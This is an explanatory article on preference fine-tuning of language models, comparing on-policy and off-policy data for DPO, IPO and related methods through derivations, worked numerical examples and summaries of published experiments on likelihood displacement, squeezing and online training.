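# Off-policy and on-policy data for preference fine-tuning of language models: when older generations help

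## What is preference fine-tuning, and when is its data off-policy?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a judgement of which response is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts two replies to a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through. Neither is wrong, but most people would know which they prefer, and such relative judgements are often easier to collect than ideal answers written from scratch.

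The literature treats a language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *sampler* is the distribution that the two compared responses come from, whether a person or a model wrote them. Data are *on-policy* when the sampler is the policy being trained, exactly as it stands at the update that uses them. All other data are *off-policy*, including the model's own output from an hour ago and text a different model wrote two years ago.

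### How a pair becomes an update

To make one training example, the sampler produces two or more responses to a prompt $x$, and a labeller picks a better one, $y^+$, and a worse one, $y^-$. The labeller may be a person, a reward model (a network that gives each response a score) or a program that checks answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a reward model for chat prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For mathematics problems, they used a program to sort the responses into correct and incorrect, then paired one chosen at random from each group. Training skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, because they gave no pair.

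Most methods then assume that a score $r(x,y)$ lies behind the judgements. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. The goal of training is a policy $\pi$ with a high expected score that stays near a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

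$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on text that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient $\tau$, which many papers write as $\beta$, controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The objective includes the penalty because a learned score is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

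The older way to optimize this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses it to improve the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes each token more or less probable depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. It also limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving the policy away from the version that generated the batch, so that each batch can be used for a few updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the separate network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward.

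Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

To see why, rewrite the objective as $-\tau$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a constant. The divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, but it soon drops out. Solving for the score gives

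$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains depends on a single quantity, the *margin*:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The margin measures how much further the policy has shifted towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one, relative to the reference. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded judgements then means minimising

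$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\tau h).$$

Computing this requires four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference. The model only has to evaluate existing text, and the formula has no term for who wrote it.

### One pair, with numbers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 under the reference. The toy policy has one adjustable logit for each response. The labeller prefers A to B, and $\tau = 0.1$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the margin is 0, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

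The gradient of the DPO loss pushes $\log\pi(y^+)$ up and $\log\pi(y^-)$ down with strength $\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)$, which here is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. With a learning rate of 10, which is far too large for a real network but gives round numbers, A's logit rises by 0.5 and B's falls by 0.5.

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not in the pair) | Margin $h$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
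| Before | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one update | 0.326 | 0.180 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.644 |

The predicted chance that A wins is now 52.5%. The strength of the next push drops slightly, to 0.0475, and keeps dropping as the margin grows. If the policy had ranked B above A, the push would have been stronger. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because, without it, the method could make the language model degenerate.

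The loss does not require the preferred response to become more likely, as A did in the toy example. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 2, the margin is again 1 and the loss again 0.644. This can happen in a real network because all responses share its weights, and the lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) cites several reports of DPO lowering both probabilities, and constructs a small case in which DPO wrongly shifts probability from preferred responses in the dataset to responses outside it. Lambert calls this effect preference displacement and suggests it as one possible reason why training on fresh responses can do better, but notes that its practical impact is not well known. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on fresh or recently refreshed responses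 to mathematics problems, however, the preferred responses did not become substantially less likely.

### The IPO loss

DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption, which causes trouble when judgements are nearly unanimous. If labellers always prefer A to B, only an infinite gap between the scores can fit the data, and the DPO solution gives B a probability of zero however large $\tau$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that small samples can produce the same effect even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and the data will then look as if everyone preferred A. This situation is typical for language models, because a particular response may appear in the data only once and so either always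 wins or always loses. They argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because the reward model in practice underfits and never reaches the infinite scores.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), drops the scores and works with the preference probabilities directly. It maximises the chance that a response from the policy beats a response from the sampler $\mu$, with the same KL penalty as before. The solution has a familiar shape:

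$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{p(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\tau},$$

where $p(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random response from $\mu$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the exponent stays finite and the penalty keeps its grip.

To turn this into a loss on pairs, each pair enters twice. In the order winner-loser the target for the margin is $1/\tau$, and in the order loser-winner it is 0. Adding the two squared errors and dropping constants leaves one target halfway between:

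$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

In the worked pair, the IPO target is $1/(2 \times 0.1) = 5$, so the loss starts at 25 and falls to 16 at a margin of 1. At a margin of 5, the odds of A against B are about 148 times their value under the reference. The loss is lowest there, and training reduces any larger margin. The DPO loss on this pair has no minimum. It is 0.474 at a margin of 5 and keeps falling as the margin grows. For two responses with a uniform reference and sampler, and A always preferred, the IPO solution gives A a probability of 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, while the DPO solution gives A 100% at both.

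The IPO solution depends explicitly on the sampler $\mu$. Changing $\mu$ changes the responses the policy is compared against, which generally changes the best policy. DPO's solution doesn't depend on $\mu$ if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and data are unlimited, but neither condition holds in practice.

### When the data arrive, and who wrote them

*Off-policy* and *on-policy* describe the source of the responses used in training, whereas *offline* and *online* describe whether new responses keep arriving while training runs. People often use "offline" and "off-policy" interchangeably. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates the two and organises the whole field by the source of the responses.

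We can measure timing by the synchronisation interval $s$, which is the number of updates the trained model goes through before the sampler receives a copy of its current weights. Lanchantin and colleagues call training offline when the sampler never gets a new copy ($s = \infty$), online when it gets one at every update ($s = 1$), and semi-online in between. They tried semi-online intervals of 5, 10 and 100.

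Authorship has more varieties. Apart from the current policy, the author may be:

- an earlier version of the same policy, which makes the data *stale*;
- other models or people, which makes the data *external*;
- an *averaged sampler*, which combines several policies, as in the mixture of current and reference policy that Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, took over from an earlier algorithm, Nash-MD, and combined with IPO.

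Zhao and colleagues count both replayed output from earlier policies and output from a teacher model as off-policy data. That category is too broad for working out when old responses help. The current policy could probably still produce a response from fifty updates ago, but it may practically never produce one from a much stronger model. Evidence that replayed output is harmless is therefore only weak evidence that teacher output is harmless too.

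| Set-up | When new responses arrive | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public dataset | Never (offline) | Other models or people: external |
| DPO as first proposed | Never (offline) | The starting model: stale after the first update |
| Iterative DPO | After each pass over the data (semi-online) | The model from the previous round: stale after the round's first update |
| Asynchronous training | Continuously, with a lag | A slightly earlier version: stale |
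| Online DPO | At every update (online) | The current policy: on-policy |

The second row is easy to misread. In the original DPO recipe, the starting model writes both responses, so the data are fully on-policy at the first update. The responses stay fixed while the policy changes, so they are stale by the thousandth update. A public dataset's category depends on who uses it, since it is external for everyone except the developers of the model that wrote it. Data can also be online and entirely off-policy, as when a stronger model answers new prompts throughout a training run.

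Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO. Calandriello and colleagues, who present online versions of both DPO and IPO, generate each pair from the current policy but take no gradient through the generation, so the update is the same as for a stored pair. Comparing offline and online DPO can therefore come close to isolating the effect of the data, which is much harder when comparing DPO with PPO.

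### Why anyone uses old data

Generation is slow because a model writes a response one token at a time, whereas a training step can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel. In a strictly online run, the trainer has to wait for new responses before every update. Lanchantin and colleagues note that if the sampler receives new weights only every $s$ updates, it can answer all the prompts for those updates in parallel, and that the possible saving grows with $s$. They expect the saving to matter most for large models, where generation takes more compute.

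Human labeling adds further delay because someone has to read both responses and choose between them. Unless training pauses in the meantime, the policy will have changed by the time the label arrives. Automatic judges are considerably faster, but any errors they make end up in the labels.

Reusing an existing dataset avoids the work of sampling and labelling new responses, and Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer using public preference data. If the model that generated the data is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the model being trained on the preferred responses, then using the result as the reference policy. This brings the reference policy closer to the model that generated the data, but does not make the two identical. Training on other models' responses has since become common. According to Lambert, the preference data for Olmo 3, an openly documented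 model from 2025, pair preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B with rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

Experiments are needed to show whether the savings reduce quality, and a common benchmark for chat models is AlpacaEval 2. A judge model, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the tested model's answers to a set of prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The *length-controlled win rate* is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins after a statistical correction for the judge's bias towards longer answers. This rate still depends heavily on the choice of judge. The same offline DPO model from Lanchantin and colleagues scores 53.2% with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 38.3% with GPT-4o, so figures from papers with different judges are not directly comparable.

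## Why does it matter which model wrote the compared responses?

As noted above, in the idealised case DPO's solution does not depend on which model wrote the responses. This case requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, labels are unlimited, the sampler gives every possible response some probability, and the policy can take any form. The choice of model can matter when these assumptions fail.

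### When the sampler drops out

Number the possible responses to a prompt, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a labeller prefers response $i$ to response $j$. The sampler draws response $i$ with probability $\mu_i$, so the pair $(i,j)$ turns up in proportion to $\mu_i\mu_j$. DPO implicitly gives each response a score $\theta_i = \tau\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $Q_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. With unlimited labels the loss is, up to a constant,

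$$\sum_{i<j}\mu_i\mu_j\Big[-P_{ij}\log Q_{ij}-(1-P_{ij})\log(1-Q_{ij})\Big].$$

Each bracket is smallest when $Q_{ij}=P_{ij}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model $P_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, so setting every $\theta_i$ equal to $r_i$ minimises all the brackets at once. The sampler only sets the weights $\mu_i\mu_j$, so this solution minimises the weighted sum whichever sampler is used.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved the converse, that if DPO's optimum is the same under every sampler that can produce all responses, the preferences must be Bradley-Terry. If a sampler produces almost nothing except responses $i$ and $j$, DPO's optimum must match $P_{ij}$ almost exactly. An optimum shared by all samplers must therefore match every pair in this way, so its scores describe the preferences completely.

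It matters that the sampler can produce every response, because the loss has no term for a response that never appears. That response's probability then depends on how the network happens to generalise. Theorists call the relevant property *coverage*, meaning how well the sampler's responses represent those the target policy would give.

A policy with limited flexibility causes a different problem. If the network cannot match every $P_{ij}$, training has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the weights $\mu_i\mu_j$ determine which pairs it fits best. A dataset full of clumsy answers from a weak model therefore makes the policy better at ranking clumsy answers, whereas on-policy data make it better at ranking the kinds of responses it produces itself.

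### Preferences that no score can describe

Even a perfectly flexible policy runs into trouble when preferences aren't Bradley-Terry, because no set of scores then fits all pairs. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives one condition for each response $k$:

$$\sum_j \mu_j Q_{kj}=\sum_j\mu_j P_{kj}.$$

The fitted scores reproduce each response's *average* win rate against the sampler, but not its win rate against each rival. The same average appears in the exponent of the IPO solution, which in this notation reads

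$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}\,\exp\!\big((P\mu)_i/\tau\big),\qquad (P\mu)_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\mu_j,$$

where Chen and colleagues write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$.

Suppose response 1 is a joke that 55% of readers prefer to any straight answer, response 2 is a good straight answer, and response 3 is a bad one that only 5% prefer to response 2. Then $P_{12}=P_{13}=0.55$ and $P_{23}=0.95$. The table gives each response's average win rate and, in brackets, its probability under IPO with a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$.

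| Sampler $\mu$ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.533 (26%) | 0.633 (71%) | 0.333 (4%) |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.5275 (49%) | 0.5225 (47%) | 0.275 (4%) |

The joke beats both other responses head to head, but it ranks second under the uniform sampler because response 2 beats response 3 so often. The joke ranks first only when response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the sampler's output. DPO ranks the three responses in the same order as IPO, since a response with a higher average win rate must also get a higher fitted score. Under the uniform sampler, DPO's best fit predicts that response 2 beats the joke 61% of the time, when the true figure is 45%, and more labels from the same sampler would not change that estimate.

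It's debatable whether the joke deserves first place, since 45% of readers prefer response 2. Chen and colleagues take their standard from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice. A response that beats every other one head to head is a *Condorcet winner*, and a good method should rank it first. For any sampler $\mu$ fixed in advance, there are preferences under which IPO fails to do so.

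For any given preferences that have such a winner, however, some sampler does rank it first. If the sampler produces the winner almost every time, the winner scores about 0.5, from ties with itself, while every other response scores less because it usually loses to the winner. But building this sampler requires knowing the winner, which training is supposed to discover. Chen and colleagues point out that well-trained models tend to write good responses more often than a uniform sampler would, so real samplers may be biased in the right direction, but they leave the design of a suitable one to future work.

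Recovering the whole ranking is harder. For some consistent rankings, the choice of sampler can put the best response anywhere from first to second-to-last. For others, no sampler that covers all responses recovers the full order.

These reversals disappear if preferences are *strongly transitive*, which means that a response's advantage over a rival never shrinks as the rival moves further down the ranking. The joke example violates this, because the joke beats the worst response by a smaller margin than the second-best response does. Under strong transitivity, a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average is at least as high however the opponents are weighted. The IPO order, measured relative to the reference, is then the same for all samplers. Bradley-Terry preferences are strongly transitive.

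Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of scored responses. After filtering, they kept 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 cyclic ones (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). I would not infer much about human preferences from that ratio, because they derived each probability from a difference between two scores, which favours transitive results. The ratio also excludes tables like the joke example, which belong to neither group.

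The sampler can still affect how much more likely the policy makes one response than another, even when it cannot change their order. For example, if three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −4, both good responses almost always beat the bad one, so comparisons with it provide little information about the difference between them. At $\tau=0.1$ and with a uniform reference, IPO makes the best response 4.9 times as likely as the second under a uniform sampler, and 8.1 times as likely under a sampler that draws the three with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, shifting the sampler towards better responses widens the gaps and reduces diversity in IPO. Their result for DPO is weaker and covers only small changes to the sampler. They also study repeated rounds, in which the effect can compound because each policy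 supplies the next round's responses.

### A pair fixes only a difference

So far we have assumed that the sampler eventually compares every pair of responses. A real dataset has one or a few pairs per prompt, and the DPO loss can fall, as in the earlier example, while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose that $\tau=0.1$, and that training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 30. The margin is now 25, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(2.5)=0.079$, even though the preferred response has become $e^5\approx148$ times less likely. IPO would penalise this result, because its target margin is 5, but its loss would be zero if the two log-probabilities fell by 5 and 10 instead.

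Lowering the probability of one long response matters mainly because the model uses the same weights for similar responses, so they become less likely too. The exact string had a negligible probability to begin with. The compared pair doesn't determine which other kinds of response become more likely instead.

Sampling new responses from the current policy during training can help correct its mistakes. As a bad response becomes more likely, the policy starts to produce it, the labeller marks it as worse than some alternative, and the next updates make it less likely. A fixed dataset contains no such example unless the model that wrote its responses happened to produce one. Fresh sampling can still fail to correct a bad response if it is too rare to appear in the samples, or if the labeller doesn't recognise the fault.

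### Similar pairs and likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it *likelihood displacement*, and Lambert calls it preference displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability.

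Their explanation starts with the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token and scores a token by comparing its vector with an internal representation of the context. Training on a pair moves that representation along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Subtracting the vectors for "No" and "Never" removes the large part they share, and what remains can point towards an unrelated token or one with the opposite meaning.

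For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from the hidden embeddings, the model's internal vectors at each position. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2.$$

The measure gives a pair of responses a higher score when the model represents them more similarly. Researchers tested it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from many models, by training on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, their likelihood rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drop in likelihood.

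In their most worrying experiment, they trained a model on its own responses. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals to non-refusals. Refusals fell from 74.4% to 33.4% of the training prompts, even though the labels favoured refusing. For Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller Google model, they fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, so most of the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this drop.

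Training on human-labelled pairs from a range of other models also did better than training on the model's own output in this experiment. But the external data differed from the model's own in its labels and in the contrast within pairs, as well as in which models wrote the responses. The model's own pairs also came from a single round of sampling before training. Sampling again during training would probably have started to produce harmful answers, and so pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance, but the experiment did not test this.

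*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an earlier argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. The argument holds when the preferred responses are distributed like samples from the reference policy. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over such samples is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which cannot be positive, so any departure from the reference lowers their average log-probability. Fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses beforehand, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested for external data, brings training closer to this case. The likelihood of preferred responses from other sources may rise or fall, and the low-CHES subsets show that it can rise.

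### Unlikely rejected responses and the squeezing effect

A second mechanism depends directly on whether the policy would have written the rejected response. Language models use a softmax to turn raw token scores, or logits, into probabilities. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that makes token $k$ less likely changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(\pi_i-\mathbf 1[i=k]).$$

Token $k$'s logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows the result for four tokens with $\eta=1$.

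| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| B | 25.0% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| C | 14.0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains nine, mostly from B and C. If the preferred response has token B at this point, that response becomes less likely too. Lowering A's probability instead spreads probability over all the alternatives.

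In the earlier example with one logit per response, the upward push on the preferred response exactly cancelled these side effects, so the logit of the response outside the pair did not move. In a real model, this cancellation stops after the two responses diverge, because their later tokens follow different prefixes and only one of the pushes applies to each prefix.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use what they call the *squeezing effect* to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. They argue that the lost probability moves to whichever response the model is already most confident in. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes part of on-policy DPO's advantage to its rejected responses, which already have substantial probability under the model and therefore weaken the squeezing effect.

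Its remedy is to add rejected responses to the fine-tuning data used before DPO, so that they are more likely when DPO begins. The other responses then lose probability more slowly. Fine-tuning on preferred responses alone does not directly make the rejected ones more likely.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can stay large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeeze to downward pushes that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

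Removing the downward push on rejected responses altogether may be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into the parts that come from preferred and rejected responses. The rejected part had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on familiar data, but later in training it affected behaviour outside the training distribution. This may be part of why DPO generalises to new data better than supervised fine-tuning does.

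Displacement and squeezing have different implications for the choice of sampler, although they are often treated as one phenomenon. Two samples from the same policy are more likely to resemble each other, which increases the risk of displacement that Razin and colleagues measured. A rejected response from another model is more likely to be one the policy would never generate, which increases squeezing. Fresh data from the current policy help with squeezing but can make displacement worse unless near-identical pairs are filtered out.

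### Changing one author at a time

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) varied the source of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled eight of the models' own answers per problem and had GPT-4 choose the best and worst, which left 5,826 pairs after filtering. External preferred responses came from the dataset's official solutions, and external rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with full marks, averaged over MATH and a second mathematics test.

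| Preferred response | Rejected response | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | External | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External | External | 26.8% | 46.6% |

For the 13B model, using an external rejected response lowers the score by 6 to 9 points, while using an external preferred response lowers it by 1.5 to 4. This fits the squeezing account, but the 33B results don't follow the same pattern. Training the 33B model on fully external pairs gives a score within a point of training on its own pairs, and the two mixed settings don't improve on the untrained model. The experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of quality, because the external rejected responses all came from one weak model and the external preferred ones were official solutions with their own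 style.

Yan and colleagues use the gradient of the DPO loss to explain why models benefit from training on their own responses. The ratio of the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, $\pi^-$, to its derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability, $\pi^+$, is $-\pi^+/\pi^-$. As the rejected response becomes rare, this ratio grows very large in magnitude, and they conclude that training then reduces to suppressing rejected responses. In a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, preferred responses first gained probability and later lost it to responses outside the data. They lost the least when both responses in the pair were likely at the start.

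The toy result is more convincing than the derivation, because a network doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The two derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to *log*-probabilities, as in the gradient given earlier, so the imbalance in real training has to come from the softmax and the shared weights, as in the squeezing effect. The measurements on the Baichuan models agree with the broader claim, since the log-probability of rejected responses fell most slowly when both responses were the model's own.

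### Reweighting external pairs

If the problem is that a dataset contains too many responses the policy would never write, one remedy is to give pairs containing them less weight. Weighted Preference Optimization, introduced in *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), derives the weights from a thought experiment. If we sampled pairs endlessly from the current policy and kept only those already labelled in the dataset, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to $\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)$, so multiplying its loss by that product should have the same effect.

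Products of hundreds of token probabilities are far too small and too variable to use directly. The method instead takes an average over the response's tokens and adjusts for how confident the model is at each position:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The loss for a pair becomes $w(x,y^+)\,w(x,y^-)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, with the weights held constant when computing the gradient. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. For the four tokens above, it is 0.44 before any push, so token A contributes a factor of 1.36 and token D a factor of 0.02. Without this denominator, prompts on which the model is confident would count more than others, even if every response came from the policy itself.

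Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, all written by other models, and averaged five runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 28.2% with DPO to 33.8% with the weights, the largest gain they report over DPO on external data. The weights raised the win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 20.6% to 24.4%, but only to 22.0% without the confidence adjustment. They also raised the Mistral model's score with IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model's score fell from 75.8% before training to 74.7% with DPO and 72.0% with the weighted version.

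Weighting pairs only by the likelihood of the rejected response worked about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the likelihood of the preferred response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. These results, from two models other than Baichuan's, are further evidence that the policy needs to learn from mistakes it would make itself.

The weights only approximate on-policy sampling. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the same confidence adjustment, the method gives the less likely one 80% of the other's weight. Exact weighting would give it only $0.8^{200}$, or about $4\times10^{-20}$, of the other's weight. Exact weights would leave almost the entire dataset unused. The milder weights use more of the data but stay closer to the original sampler's distribution.

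Reweighting, whether exact or approximate, cannot add a response that is missing from the dataset. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not close the gap to on-policy data. For example, if a model has started to comply with unsafe requests and its dataset contains only pairs of refusals, no weighting can supply an example in which the harmful answer is the rejected one.

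## How much does fresh data gain in experiments?

Much of the support for on-policy data comes from experiments in 2024 that ran the same losses on old and new pairs. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Their offline runs used existing datasets of human judgements on responses that PaLM 2 had not written. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose the better one. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering helpfully or harmlessly (two datasets from Anthropic). They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that is zero once the margin is large enough. Human raters compared the best online and offline models and scored their answers from 1 to 5.

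| Task and loss | Fresh pairs win | Tie | Fixed pairs win | Mean score (fresh / fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

Online DPO also wrote longer summaries, which judges tend to like, but it still scored higher among summaries of similar length.

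On TL;DR, with Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving and took the lead after 4,000. By then the online run had used about 512,000 newly labelled pairs (4,000 updates of 128 pairs each), whereas the offline run had only its fixed dataset, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data.

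### Fresh responses or better labels?

The online runs also used a different labeller from the offline runs. When Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on TL;DR with smaller labellers, the result reversed. Judged by Gemini Pro, the online model beat the offline one in 82% of comparisons with labels from PaLM 2-L, 47% with PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the model trained with PaLM 2-XS labels 3.41, just below offline DPO's 3.46.

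All three online runs sampled from the current policy, so the headline result depends heavily on a good labeller. But fresh responses may still have helped. PaLM 2-XS is probably a worse judge than the people who labelled the fixed dataset, so a near tie in the human scores could mean that fresh responses made up for worse labels. A run on the Helpfulness task also suggests this, since a PaLM 2-S policy trained with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons. The main comparisons don't include an offline run on the old responses with PaLM 2-L's labels, which would be needed to separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of better labels.

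*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same preference labels as the starting point for online and offline training. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter T5X model on human judgements, treated its preferences as the truth, and used this "golden" model to relabel each dataset. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online policy trained on fresh responses judged by a 770-million-parameter proxy model, which had learned from the same pairs and only imperfectly reproduced the golden model's preferences.

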